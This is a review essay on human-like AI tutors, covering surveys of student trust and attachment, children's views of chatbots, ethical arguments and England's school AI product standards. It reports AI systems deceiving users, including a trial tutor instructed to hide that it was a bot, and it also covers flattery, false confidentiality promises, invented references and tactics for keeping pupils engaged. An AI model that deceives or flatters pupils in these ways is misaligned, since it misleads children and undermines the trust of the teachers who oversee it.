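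Trust in the accuracy of AI was not significantly linked to reliance once the other factors were in the model (0.11). Jiang and Wang calculated that they had only a 37% chance of detecting a link that small, so trust may still matter. But the result fits the idea that some students rely on AI because they like it or want to finish quickly, more than because they think it is accurate. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might do little to reduce those students' reliance.

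Lan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, surveyed 538 other Chinese students. Students who found their chatbot more human-like also reported more attachment to it and trust in it, and those with more attachment and trust used it more for learning. That use may be sensible, and the results don't show whether students believed wrong answers.

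In a survey of 229 undergraduates, Pitts and Motamedi distinguished two kinds of trust in chatbots. "Human-like" trust is the belief that a chatbot is competent, well-meaning and honest, while "system-like" trust is the belief that it works, helps and is reliable. Students' willingness to depend on the chatbot was more closely linked to human-like trust, but how useful they found it and whether they intended to use it were more closely linked to system-like trust. If the pattern is real, a friendlier manner could make students more willing to depend on a chatbot, and a better record of correct answers could make them more inclined to use it.

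### Why a survey at one time can't show direction

All three surveys collected answers from each student only once, so they can't show whether human-likeness leads to reliance. Students might use a tutor more because it feels like a friend, or they might come to see it as a friend because they use it every day. Lan and colleagues used a statistical model in which human-likeness leads to attachment, then to trust and finally to use. They chose that direction in advance, and their survey could not test it.

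A third factor could also cause both attachment to the tutor and heavy reliance on it. Suppose 100 students usually study alone and 100 usually study with friends. Of those who study alone, 60% feel attached to the tutor and 60% rely on it heavily. Of those who study with friends, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that within each group, attached students are no more likely than others to rely on it heavily.

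| | Attached | Not attached |
|---|---|---|
| Study alone, rely heavily | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 |
| Study with friends, rely heavily | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All students, rely heavily | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

A survey of all 200 students would find that attached students are one and a half times as likely as other students to rely heavily on the tutor. But making the tutor less lovable wouldn't reduce reliance, because attachment doesn't affect it in this example. Researchers can adjust for studying alone if they ask about it, but they can't adjust for factors they didn't ask about.

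The way people answer surveys can also create a link, because someone who tends to agree with statements will agree both that AI feels like a companion and that it is indispensable. Jiang and Wang estimated that this kind of problem accounted for about 16% of the variation in answers. Adjusting for it reduced the link between attachment and dependency only from 0.28 to 0.25, so it probably isn't the main explanation. Repeated surveys would show whether attachment or heavy use tends to come first.

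### Children who know it's a machine

Children can treat a chatbot as a social being while knowing that it is a machine. Jayathilake and Ma (2026) call this "dual consciousness" in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, a review of 35 studies of under-18s, eight of which described it. For example, a child might say that a chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask it about its favourite colour. This complicates the common worry among adults that children will mistake a chatbot for a person.

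The behaviour resembles play, in which a child can worry that a teddy bear is cold without believing that it feels anything. A reminder such as "I am an AI" may therefore give many children no new information. Some children in the studies could predict when a chatbot would say "As an AI language model...".

A child can know that a tutor is a machine without knowing that it can be wrong. The child might even conclude that a chatbot must be right about fractions because people programmed it. Several studies in the review found that children saw AI as cleverer than themselves, and one child felt "like an idiot" beside it. A child who feels that way may be reluctant to question an answer, whether or not the chatbot is friendly.

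Twenty of the 35 studies described a social tie between children and chatbots. Children saw chatbots as teachers, playmates, close friends or parental figures, and some said "please" and "thank you" to them. In twelve studies, children explained failures in human terms, and some said a silent chatbot was "hungry", "tired" or "dead". This could affect reliance if a child who thinks the tutor is tired waits and asks again when it would be better to doubt the tutor or ask a teacher.

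In ten studies, children attributed human qualities to chatbots that appeared as non-human things, such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that fluent conversation alone may be enough to make a chatbot seem human to a child. Replacing a tutor's human face with a robot or a cartoon animal might therefore have little effect on how children treat it.

These are counts of studies, so they don't show how common any behaviour is among children. If one child in a study of 20 called the chatbot a friend, that study could count towards the total. Most of the studies were short, often a single session, and few included children under six or teenagers over 16. Jayathilake and Ma also report that some reactions, such as treating a chatbot as a romantic partner, appeared only among adolescents, but that finding came from one study and is weak evidence about age differences. The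 review did not measure whether children accepted more wrong answers from chatbots they saw as friends.

### Companion use among young people

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey, published in November 2026, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

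Only about 7% of the young people lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of them used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so most companion users must have had such a friendship. The figures don't support the idea that AI companionship is mainly for young people with nobody else to talk to.

Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness. As with the student surveys, this could mean that lonely people turn to AI, that time with AI makes people lonelier, or that something else, such as moving to a new town, leads to both. People with a close friend can still be lonely, since the friend may live far away.

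The survey is also about companionship in general, not tutors. A student who once asked a chatbot to keep them company on a boring evening is not necessarily dependent on it, and may never have used it for homework. But many students use the same general chatbot for both. A tutoring product with a strictly factual manner would not stop a student from talking to ChatGPT as a friend in another tab.

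### What a test in a real course would need

The main thing missing from this research is an experiment that changes an AI tutor's manner in a real course and measures how often students accept its mistakes. One version of the tutor could use a name, warm language and phrases such as "I'm proud of you", while the other explained the same steps plainly. Both would need to give the same answers at the same speed.

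To measure acceptance, researchers could ask students to write down their own answer before they see the tutor's, then record whether they change it. The researchers would make some of the tutor's answers wrong on purpose, so they could measure both how often students abandon a right answer for a wrong one and how often they reject good advice. Waiting for the tutor's natural mistakes would avoid deliberately misleading students, but students might ask a friendly tutor different questions, and the two versions of the tutor would then make different mistakes.

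If each student in such an experiment saw one planted mistake, about 170 students per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 55%. A large university course could provide that many. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 students per version, or several planted mistakes for each student.

The experiment should also last for most of a term. A friendly tutor may charm students in the first week, but they may ignore its manner by the sixth, or they may check its answers less as they get used to it. Researchers would have to correct every planted mistake well before any exam that counts. A short test without the tutor, given just before those corrections, would show how many of the wrong answers students had learned.

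## What are the ethical arguments for and against human-like tutors?

Critics of human-like tutors mainly object that a program should not pretend to care about a student. Defenders reply that a warm manner helps students who are too anxious or ashamed to ask a person for help. Research could test the empirical premises on both sides, but not the moral ones.

| Argument | Empirical premise | Moral premise |
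|---|---|---|
| Against: deception | Students take caring words as a sign of real care | Nobody should lead students to believe in care that doesn't exist |
| Against: disclosure | A friendly tutor gets students to reveal more | Schools should not draw private information from students who can't opt out |
| Against: authority | Students believe a human-like tutor more, whether or not it is right | Designers should not win trust by means unrelated to accuracy |
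| Against: displacement | Tutors take the place of teachers and classmates | Those relationships matter for more than grades |
| Against: profit | Companies make tutors friendlier to keep students using them | A school product should put the student's interests first |
| For: anxious students | Warmth gets them to ask questions | Schools owe most to those who find it hardest to ask |
| For: fear of judgement | Some students fear a machine's judgement less than a person's | Students should be able to get help without shame |
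| For: keeping students | A cold tutor drives away those who most need help | A design that loses them is unfair, even if it suits everyone else |

People who agreed on everything in the middle column could still disagree about what schools should do.

### Does a caring tutor deceive students?

In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick warns of the chatbot, "It is lying to you." The education researcher Sabbaghan (2026) makes a more detailed case about schools in *Should AI Chatbots Simulate Care for Students?* Even a tutor that never calls itself a friend can simulate care through its tone, memory, praise and phrases such as "I'm proud of you". Sabbaghan objects that this makes the child feel they have a stable relationship with something that has no responsibility for them.

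The best reply is that many students aren't fooled. In the studies reviewed by Jayathilake and Ma, children often treated a chatbot socially while knowing it was a machine. On this view, "I'm proud of you" is a convention, like "Dear" at the top of a formal letter. This is a reasonable defence of stock phrases, but a poor one of a tutor that types "I was thinking about you last night", which is false, or of one whose designers tell it to hide that it is a program, as LearnLM's did.

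A related objection applies even if nobody is fooled. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* recalls Weizenbaum's 1977 warning that using a chatbot for therapy undermined the point of therapy, because patients knew its messages did not express a real person's acceptance. A teacher's praise may work the same way, since it means something partly because the teacher could have withheld it. But a student who only wants to know whether a step in their work is correct loses nothing if a machine checks it.

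Some people think there may be real feelings behind a chatbot's words. Gleick's main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who decided after long conversations with Claude that it was conscious. Critics of simulated care don't have to settle whether chatbots have feelings, because even if one did, a line its designers told it to use would not be evidence that it was proud of a particular pupil.

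### Students who can't opt out

In May 2026 the Alberta Teachers' Association, which has 50,000 members in Canada, resolved that schools should not use AI that simulates friendship, counselling or intimate relationships. In an interview for Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Phil McRae, the association's executive officer, points out that schools run police checks on every volunteer, and asks how they could then admit a system that tells children "tell me your secrets" and "I won't tell anybody else about this". The second statement is also untrue if the company stores the conversation. McRae says eight in ten of the teachers use AI very regularly, so they aren't against it in general.

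Students who dislike a friendly tutor can't delete it, as they could an app at home, if their course requires it. They can also end up with a confidant without looking for one. Piotrowska (2025), in *Universities must respond to students' emotional reliance on AI*, describes an MIT study of an online community for people with AI partners. Most members had formed the relationship unintentionally, after opening ChatGPT for homework or other work. Because everyone in the community had an AI partner, the study can't show how often this happens to students.

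Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, offer the most practical reply. Henkel helped build Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp. The team focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. This deals with disclosure more directly than a rule about wording does, because a tutor that never says "I" could still ask a child how things are at home. But it requires a person or a program to check what the child writes.

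Students plausibly reveal more to a friendlier tutor, but the trials of LearnLM and Teachy Mini did not measure this. The objection to asking students for secrets in a compulsory course would apply even if few of them replied, because it is an objection to the asking itself.

### Unearned authority

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* argues that people who see a chatbot as more human will probably trust more of what it tells them, accurate or not. It cites a test in which 11% to 43% of the references that GPT-4 listed were invented. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers accept that the problem may fade or disappear. If mistakes become rarer, they would do less total harm, but students might also stop checking for them.

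Another worry is that students will feel guilty about questioning a friendly machine. *Digital anthropomorphism and the psychology of trust in generative AI tutors* (2025), an opinion article, suggests this but labels several such claims as hypotheses that still need testing in classrooms. The best support so far comes from the experiment in which people looking up information agreed more with a warm chatbot's mistakes than with a neutral one's.

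Students can also trust an impersonal tutor more than they should. *Digital anthropomorphism and the psychology of trust in generative AI tutors* notes that students often find feedback more useful when it is delivered confidently, even if it is wrong, so a false formula in flat textbook prose may be just as convincing as one from a friendly tutor. Distrust can also do harm, and *The Double-Edged Sword* cites cases in which students would have done better if they had trusted a chatbot more.

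Teachers could try to improve students' judgement directly. *The Double-Edged Sword* proposes inoculation, in which a teacher explains how chatbots make things up, then shows the class an example, such as an analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote. The opinion article suggests that students rewrite a chatbot's friendly reply in purely technical terms and compare how reliable the two versions seem. TeachThought's *When AI Feels Human* recommends a similar exercise. Inoculation has made people less susceptible to misinformation about climate change and vaccines, but the researchers say it still needs to be tested for chatbots.

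A tutor can also gain authority from the role it plays. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe a "personhood conferral problem", in which an AI that imitates a teacher's presence starts to take on the roles of mentor, evaluator and emotional supporter. Suppose a tutor tells a student that she isn't cut out for engineering. She can't check that verdict in a textbook, as she could check the tutor's algebra, and she may accept it because it seems to come from someone who knows her.

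### Replacing teachers and classmates

According to Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, students learn through strong relationships with qualified teachers, not when schools lock them into dealings with "an anthropomorphic machine". Sherry Turkle fears that chatbots will also change what people expect of each other. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she tells Hayes (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. By that standard, students would think less of a classmate who gets tired, busy or bored with fractions, because an AI tutor never does.

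Piotrowska thinks a lack of human attention drives students to chatbots, not the other way round. If so, a tutor doesn't take human help away from students who had nobody to ask. One of Piotrowska's research students used ChatGPT as "an emotional crutch" and said it understood him better than his therapist did, because "It remembers me, my problems and my stories better." Piotrowska also cites a study from King's College London in which nearly three-quarters of respondents felt lonely at university.

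That is a strong reply on behalf of an individual student, but it doesn't answer McRae's concern about schools, which is that shortages should lead to more investment in people. If a school has too few counsellors, its managers could treat a caring chatbot as a cheap substitute and never hire more. An ordinary trial would miss this, because students with and without the chatbot would attend the same understaffed school.

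Both claims about displacement are empirical, and neither has much evidence yet. Brookings' *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* (2026) calls for more research.

### Who profits from a friendly tutor?

Sabbaghan expects companies to have strong incentives to make AI systems feel more personal and caring. A human-like persona may also help sell a product before any pupil has used it. *Oak National Academy’s Aila, Education AI Companies and the Anthropomorphising of AI* (Clarke, 2026) examined how far education AI companies use human-like language on their websites to appeal to educators.

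The strength of the incentive depends on who pays. A company that earns money from advertising or from students' monthly subscriptions gains when students keep coming back. A company that charges a school a flat fee has to pay for the computing behind every extra message, but it may still want heavy use to point to when the school decides whether to renew.

The fact that companies profit from human-like features is mainly a reason for schools to distrust the companies' own engagement figures. It doesn't make the features harmful, since companies also profit from clear explanations.

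### The case for warmth

*Digital anthropomorphism* also presents a case for human-like tutors. It suggests that students with maths anxiety, or with little access to human tutors, may respond well to patient, non-judgmental feedback. Shy students may find it easier to talk to a friendly program than to speak up in class. Piotrowska, who worries about emotional reliance, accepts that some students ask AI questions they are too ashamed to ask their peers, tutors or counsellors.

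Some indirect evidence supports this. In the South Korean programming course, students who had held back questions from a human instructor used the chatbot more than the others. But the study did not compare the chatbot with a colder version, so its manner may not have been why they used it more.

A further argument for human-like tutors is that a cold tutor is unfair to students who lack confidence. Confident students will put up with a curt reply, but a student who already expects to fail may close the window and not come back. Nobody has shown that this happens with AI tutors, but it would be easy to miss. If the data leave out students who quit, a cold tutor's average results could even look better.

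The arguments are hard to weigh because both sides cite anxious and lonely students. Defenders want tutors to be warm towards these students, who find it hard to ask for help, while Qadir and Mumtaz want extra protection for them because they may be more likely to become dependent. Both could be right about the same student. In the study by Kim's team, adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot were more anxious on average than those who preferred the plain one, which fits either argument.

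### Kindness without a persona

Many of the benefits of a warm tutor don't seem to require it to act like a person. The table's judgement on each benefit is tentative because no trial has separated the effects of a kind tone from those of a human persona in a real course.

| Benefit | What probably produces it | Does it need a human persona? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a "stupid" question without shame | Knowing that no person will judge it | No, and a convincing persona could bring the shame back |
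| Carrying on after a mistake | Patient, specific encouragement | Probably not |
| Help that takes past difficulties into account | A record of the student's earlier work | No |
| Practising a conversation in a foreign language | A character to talk to | Yes, during the exercise |
| Company late at night | The sense that someone is there | Probably, and this is what critics most object to |

The first row is a problem for the argument that AI tutors should be human-like because students fear machines less. Students are less afraid of these tutors because they are machines, and Vu and colleagues found that believing a tutor is human can make some students more worried about mistakes.

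An AI tutor can easily encourage a student without claiming to have feelings. Instead of "I'm so proud of you! I know how scary fractions are," it could write "That was the hardest step, and you got it right. Lots of people find fractions difficult at first." The second version is just as kind, and everything in it can be true.

Sabbaghan takes a similar position, supporting learning about AI and learning with AI, within limits, but rejecting being cared for by AI. In this view, an AI tutor may give feedback on a paragraph because the focus stays on the task, but it should not invite students to confide in it or present itself as a mentor.

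Some official definitions don't make this distinction. The glossary of Education International, a global federation of teachers' organisations, lists warmth among the features that make AI anthropomorphic, alongside personality, emotion, memory and voice. A school that banned everything on that list would also ban the kind version of the fractions message. McRae admits that teachers haven't yet worked out what counts as anthropomorphic, including whether a general chatbot counts if a student can prompt it to act as a friend.

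Role-play is the clearest case for a persona. TeachThought argues that deliberate personas can support engagement and inquiry. The Alberta teachers would allow simulated historical figures if they are clearly labelled and serve a particular lesson, and simulated living people only with those people's informed consent. A twenty-minute interview with a labelled Napoleon has an obvious end, unlike a tutor persona that keeps the same name and claims the same feelings all year.

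Qadir and Mumtaz suggest adjusting a tutor's human-likeness to the task, with some warmth when a student is frustrated and less during difficult technical work. They cite a study of 56 students who used Betty's Brain with a small robot. Students who found the robot more sociable performed worse. The robot may have distracted them, or students who were struggling may have paid it more attention.

### Should students learn to be polite to chatbots?

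The usual argument for courtesy is that it is good for the student's character, whether or not the chatbot has feelings. Regev (2026), in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, takes this argument from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people had no direct duties to animals but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people. Love of All Wisdom (2026), a philosophy blog, reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle, who held that actions form habits, and from Confucius, who thought etiquette central to virtue. A Cambridge University Press blog post (2025) adds that children copy how adults talk to AI. Its author fears that people will end up treating each other the way they treat machines.

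All of these arguments depend on the empirical claim that manners towards chatbots carry over to people. Regev considers the counterexample of violent video games, which decades of research have not shown to cause violence, and replies that people have a rapport with chatbots, which they ask for advice and tell their secrets, but not with a random character in a game. That is possible, but Regev offers no direct evidence. The essay mentions that the FBI tracks animal cruelty because it often comes before violence against people. But people who hurt animals may already be violent, and they are hurting something that suffers.

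Even if the premise is true, an argument against spending an hour insulting a tutor doesn't show that students should add "please" to their requests. Brevity is a different habit from cruelty, and a student who types "explain step 3" is using software in the normal way.

Others think courtesy teaches the wrong lesson. WNYC's *Should You Be Polite to Robots?* discusses a *New York Magazine* writer who discouraged her daughter from being kind to chatbots. In *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, the educator Ross (2026) is torn. Ross uses polite language when demonstrating prompts to a class because students copy their teachers, but worries they will conclude that the chatbot deserves courtesy for the same reason a person does. Ross is also convinced that if schools punish students for abusing AI, students will equate it with humans.

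A new Anthropic rule on abusive behaviour towards its models makes this dilemma more pressing. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule, which took effect on 12 November. Sood (2026) explains in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that it covers extreme, deliberate abuse, not everyday frustration or criticism. The main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation. Ross points out that a student could easily take this as a sign of hurt feelings.

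*The Double-Edged Sword* describes an experiment that gives some support to that worry. Participants walked through a misty virtual forest after researchers told them there was either a 5% or a 95% chance of meeting another being. The forest was always empty, but those who expected company "detected" someone more often. If a school hints that a tutor can be hurt, pupils might similarly see signs of hurt, though a maths lesson is a very different setting from the experiment.

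Qadir and Mumtaz suspect that thanking an AI tutor and apologising to it may lead students to treat it as a legitimate authority or a confidant, but their data can't show this. They analysed 104,984 YouTube comments, some on AI-generated debates about philosophy and others on engineering tutorials made by people. In a hand-coded sample of 150 comments of each kind, 21 thanked the human creators and none thanked an AI. The lack of thanks to the AI is hard to reconcile with their claim to have found "strong anthropomorphic projection". But it is weak evidence about tutoring either way, because viewers of a debate had not asked the AI for help and so had no reason to thank it.

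Teachers can avoid most of the dilemma by explaining why they ask students to be polite. A teacher might say, "We're polite here because it's a good habit, and the program won't mind if you forget." Children who already know that a chatbot is a machine should be able to understand this.

Getting better answers is a weaker reason for students to be polite. Ross cites one small study in which rude prompts outperformed polite ones on GPT-4o, and earlier research in which rudeness often made answers worse. Machajewski (2026), in *Why Saying "Thank You" to Your Chatbot Might Actually Make It Work Better*, bases the case for thanks on Anthropic's research into emotion-like states inside Claude, which the company does not present as evidence of consciousness. Students who learn manners as a way to get better answers will lose that reason to be polite if a later model responds better to orders.

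### Studying and monitoring students' messages

Researchers who study social talk have to read messages that students may regard as private. They should at least ask for consent, which means more when students can refuse without penalty. Students might agree to please the instructor unless they are promised, as the StudyChat students were, that their choice won't affect their grades.

The ethics of studying public comments are less clear-cut. Qadir and Mumtaz replaced YouTube users' names with anonymous codes, but they also quoted comments word for word and included the number of likes, so a reader could probably find the originals with a search. Whether choosing to post in public makes it acceptable for researchers to classify commenters' emotions without asking is a moral question, and the standard should be stricter for a pupil's private messages to a tutor.

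The same study shows how badly software can infer emotion. Its software labelled 73% of commenters on the AI debates "Emotional Broadcasters", but commenters could get that label just by writing at least 100 words, emotional or not. In the hand-coded sample, 84% of comments on the debates had a neutral tone. That sample consisted mostly of top-rated comments, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make the label doubtful. Qadir and Mumtaz acknowledge that no human coders validated the software's results.

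Wrongly labelling a pupil "emotional" on their record could change how teachers treat them for years, whereas a wrong label on a YouTube comment does little harm. Qadir and Mumtaz recommend that institutions monitor lonely or struggling students and refer them to human support. That would require far more accurate labels than theirs, and even a good classifier produces many false alarms when the thing being detected is rare.

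Monitoring can also undo one of the main benefits of an AI tutor, because students who know that their teacher reads every chat may be as afraid of asking a stupid question as they were in class. But if nobody checks, a message about self-harm may go unanswered. A reasonable compromise is to pass on only messages that suggest danger, to a named adult trained to respond, and to tell students about this beforehand. The teacher doesn't need to know which pupils say thank you, and researchers can usually work with totals. Students should also be able to see any label the software gives them and ask a person to correct it.

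## What do current rules require of tutor design, and does the evidence support them?

In England, the government expects companies not to make AI tutors for schools seem like people. A tutor should not call itself "I", have a human-seeming name or ask pupils about their feelings, and it should report to teachers on how emotionally each pupil engages with it. The law doesn't yet require companies to comply. The rule against "I" is the best known of these, but it has some of the weakest evidence behind it.

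### Who has to follow the English standards?

The Department for Education sets out its expectations in *Generative AI* (2026), product safety standards mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges, though schools can also use them to choose products. The version dated 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* still treated it as the current version in September 2026.

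The standards have no legal force of their own. Chantler-Hicks calls them "non-statutory" in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, and the department only "continues to encourage" companies to comply in a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*.

Schools, however, must follow the government's statutory safeguarding guidance. According to *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, a guide by the online-safety charity SWGfL, the version in force since 1 September refers schools to the standards for help with filtering and monitoring. It also now lists chatbots that simulate human interaction as a possible source of harmful contact. A school that bought a tutor designed to act as a child's best friend might therefore struggle to defend the choice, but the reference to the standards doesn't make every line in them about avatars a legal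 duty.

The standards may soon become more binding. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticised ministers for rejecting enforceable standards during a debate on a schools bill and promising only to "consider consulting" on certification. The department consulted on certification in November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government will run the scheme itself and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

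A week later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) covered a reply by the education minister Paul Waugh to a Conservative question. If Waugh meant all chatbots, his reply would contradict the department's standards, which list "personal tutors and chatbots" among the educational uses they cover. He may have meant only general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The government's reasons

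Bridget Phillipson gave the government's reasons in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, on the day the new version came out. She said AI that mimics people's social cues can "foster in our children unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure", and that the risks to emotional and social development were greatest for young pupils and those with special educational needs. She also mentioned high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm.

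The department had consulted more than a thousand young people, who said they valued personal attention from teachers and time with friends. Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomes how closely the standards follow pupils' views. One of the pupils' ideas was a "schools mode", in which AI helps them work through a problem instead of giving them the answer.

Phillipson's statement that research "confirms" the claim about trust and disclosure is too strong. Experiments on trust have had mixed results, and no trial of an AI tutor has measured whether a human-like manner makes pupils disclose more. The self-harm cases involved unregulated chatbots rather than school tutors, so they support emergency procedures more than rules about pronouns. A government can still reasonably act on incomplete evidence when children might be harmed, and the department says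 it may change the standards as research develops.

### Names, avatars and "I"

The department says a tutor should avoid "I think" and anything else that implies emotions, consciousness, personhood or a will of its own. The department's example of acceptable wording is "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". The tutor should also avoid names, descriptions, avatars and characters that could make it seem like a person.

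The evidence on "I" is mildly against the rule. Adults in the pronoun experiment rated a program about as human-like and accurate whether it called itself "I" or "the system", though nobody seems to have repeated this with children. A seven-year-old may also find the official alternative, "this system generates suggestions", harder to follow than "I think". The rule still allows a tutor to call the pupil "you", which often helped students in Richard Mayer's research.

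The rule on characters may mean pupils learn a little less. On-screen characters raise test scores slightly, and the rule would probably prohibit Herman the Bug, a cartoon insect with a name and personality. It also isn't clear that removing characters would make pupils less attached to a tutor. A name alone didn't change how human an AI agent seemed to adults, and children have attributed human qualities to chatbots presented as an emu and a tree.

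The wider rule against implying emotions doesn't depend on these experiments, because a tutor that tells a pupil "I missed you" is saying something false.

### The exception for role-play

A tutor may use a name and say "I" during role-play if the activity is time-limited, serves a teaching purpose and is "clearly framed and visually bounded". For example, a French tutor could play a waiter called Luc for ten minutes, with the role-play shown inside a coloured border, and then return to its usual wording.

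This is a sensible compromise, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether it works. The Italian students' role-plays with chatbots had no border and no plain version for comparison. Researchers could test whether pupils still treat the tutor as Luc after the border disappears.

The exception covers names and "I", but the separate rule against prompting personal conversations has no matching exception. "What did you do at the weekend?" is an ordinary question in a language lesson, but a pupil might answer that they visited their father in prison. A cautious company could give the pupil a role too, so that Luc asks the pupil, playing a tourist, about an invented holiday.

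The department seems to expect such difficulties. It and the University of Oxford invited people to submit imagined examples of products that meet the standards, break them or fall in between. The organisers planned to publish a selection online to help people respond to the consultation.

### Personal questions and reminders about people

The department says tutors should keep their questions to the learning task and should not try to build personal relationships. It also warns against phrases that could isolate a child, such as "No one else will understand". The robot Teachy Mini might break the first rule because it began by asking learners about their hobbies, but a tutor could ask which topics a pupil had already studied.

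There is no direct evidence yet on whether personal questions from a tutor harm pupils. But this rule is better targeted than the one on pronouns because it limits the questions themselves, while the pronoun rule relies on a guess about which design features encourage pupils to confide.

AI tutors should also remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships. The suggested wording, "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this", is more useful than "I am an AI", because many children already know they are talking to an AI. Nobody seems to have tested the suggested wording in a tutor. The best indirect support is that pupils using AI tutoring software learned more skills when they also had human tutors, but a message recommending a teacher is a poor substitute for having one available.

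### Time limits and goodbyes

The standards call for default time limits, including a hard limit that ends the session until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. A tutor should not change how it responds when a pupil tries to leave, and it should not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. In Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026), Waugh, a minister, similarly worries that companies behind other products use game-like features to increase screen time.

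Some evidence supports time limits, since heavier users in the four-week ChatGPT study reported more problematic use. But that correlation can't show that a limit would have helped them, or how many minutes to allow. A hard limit could also lock out a pupil revising the night before an exam, when no teacher is around to reset it. This would most hurt pupils with nobody at home to help them.

The rule on goodbyes needs less evidence because it costs pupils almost nothing. A message such as "Leaving already?" doesn't teach anyone algebra.

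### Reports on each pupil's emotions

The most ambitious rules concern monitoring. Products should report "the level of personal and emotional engagement by each user" to teachers, without directly revealing what the pupil wrote. They should also look for warning signs, including repeated greetings, reluctance to end sessions, and disclosures about feelings or family. If a pattern suggests emotional dependence, the product should notify the school's designated safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection.

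The evidence contradicts the assumption that software can reliably detect dependence in individual pupils, because even a good classifier raises many false alarms when the cue is rare. Repeated greetings are an especially poor sign of dependence, since some pupils say hello out of habit and a tutor that opens every session with "Hello!" encourages the greetings it reports.

Hiding what pupils wrote protects their privacy but makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose Amir uses the tutor to draft a story about a grandmother's funeral, and the software reports "high emotional engagement". His English teacher would recognise the story but can see only the label. The safeguarding lead would need to see the messages to correct the error, and the standards allow authorised staff to access stored data.

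Under a separate section on mental health, products should detect distress, including mentions of suicide or self-harm. The argument for monitoring is much stronger here because missing such a message could be disastrous. The section also lists much vaguer signs, such as "negative emotional cues" and spikes in night-time use, which could just mean that a pupil has a deadline.

### Flattery and false confidence

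The section on manipulation applies to products for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out deception, unjustified confidence, using guilt or fear to motivate pupils, and flattery such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" It also rules out peer pressure, such as telling a pupil that classmates have already finished. The instruction for LearnLM to hide that it was a bot in the 2025 trial seems to conflict with the rule on deception.

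The closest evidence for the rule on flattery is the experiment in which people agreed more with a warm chatbot's mistakes than with a neutral one's. But warmth and flattery are different, and the standards don't ban warmth. A tutor with no name that never said "I" could still be warm enough to make students more likely to agree with its mistakes.

The rule on confidence can also conflict with the rules on personhood, because a useful warning such as "I'm not sure" makes the program sound human. A company can satisfy both with "This answer may be wrong. Check it against the example on page 12."

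Davies suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards. Companies often build them on general models tuned towards flattery and fast answers, and then have to work against those tendencies.

### One reply, rewritten

In this invented example, Priya is solving 5 − 2(x − 3) = 7. On the second line she writes 5 − 2x − 6 = 7, which should have +6 instead of −6. The table shows a friendly tutor's reply and a version meant to follow the standards.

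| Friendly reply | Rewritten reply | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Welcome back!" | "Welcome back!" | None needed, since websites use this phrase without seeming human |
| "I love how hard you're working." | "You've tried every question, and the first three are right." | Removes "I" and the claim to a feeling |
| "I think line two should have +6." | "Line two has a sign error. What is −2 times −3?" | Removes "I think" and gives a hint before the answer |
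| "You seem a bit down today. Is everything OK at home?" | (Deleted) | Asks for a personal disclosure |
| "I'm always here for you." | "If it still doesn't work out, try showing line two to a classmate or your teacher." | Replaces a promise of friendship with a suggestion to ask a person |

The rewritten reply still welcomes Priya, recognises her effort and helps her correct the mistake herself. Its praise is also more informative because it identifies which answers are right. If she then types "do you ever get sick of me lol", the tutor can reply, "No, this program can't get tired or annoyed. It's fine to ask again," which is true and at least as reassuring as "Never!"

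The main loss is that the tutor doesn't ask Priya how she is. A teacher who noticed that a pupil seemed miserable would ask, and some pupils will never raise a problem unless asked. If Priya brings up distress herself, the tutor should respond supportively and direct her to human help.

The standards are less clear on whether the tutor could add "That sounds hard." The department wants replies to distressed pupils to be "non-validating". This could mean that a tutor shouldn't agree with a pupil who says everything is hopeless, or that it shouldn't acknowledge the pupil's feelings at all. The first reading is kinder and more sensible.

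### Do rules on wording miss the real risk?

Hills and Henkel argue that rules about wording may not address the underlying safety concerns. They cite the pronoun experiment and the four-week ChatGPT study, in which a more expressive voice did not lead to worse wellbeing than text. In their account, wellbeing depended on how much people used the chatbot and how they perceived it.

Both studies involved adults, as Hills and Henkel acknowledge, and the text version of ChatGPT was often empathetic too. If people's perception of a chatbot matters, designers still have a reason to care about what shapes that perception, even if the chatbot's use of "I" turns out to have little effect.

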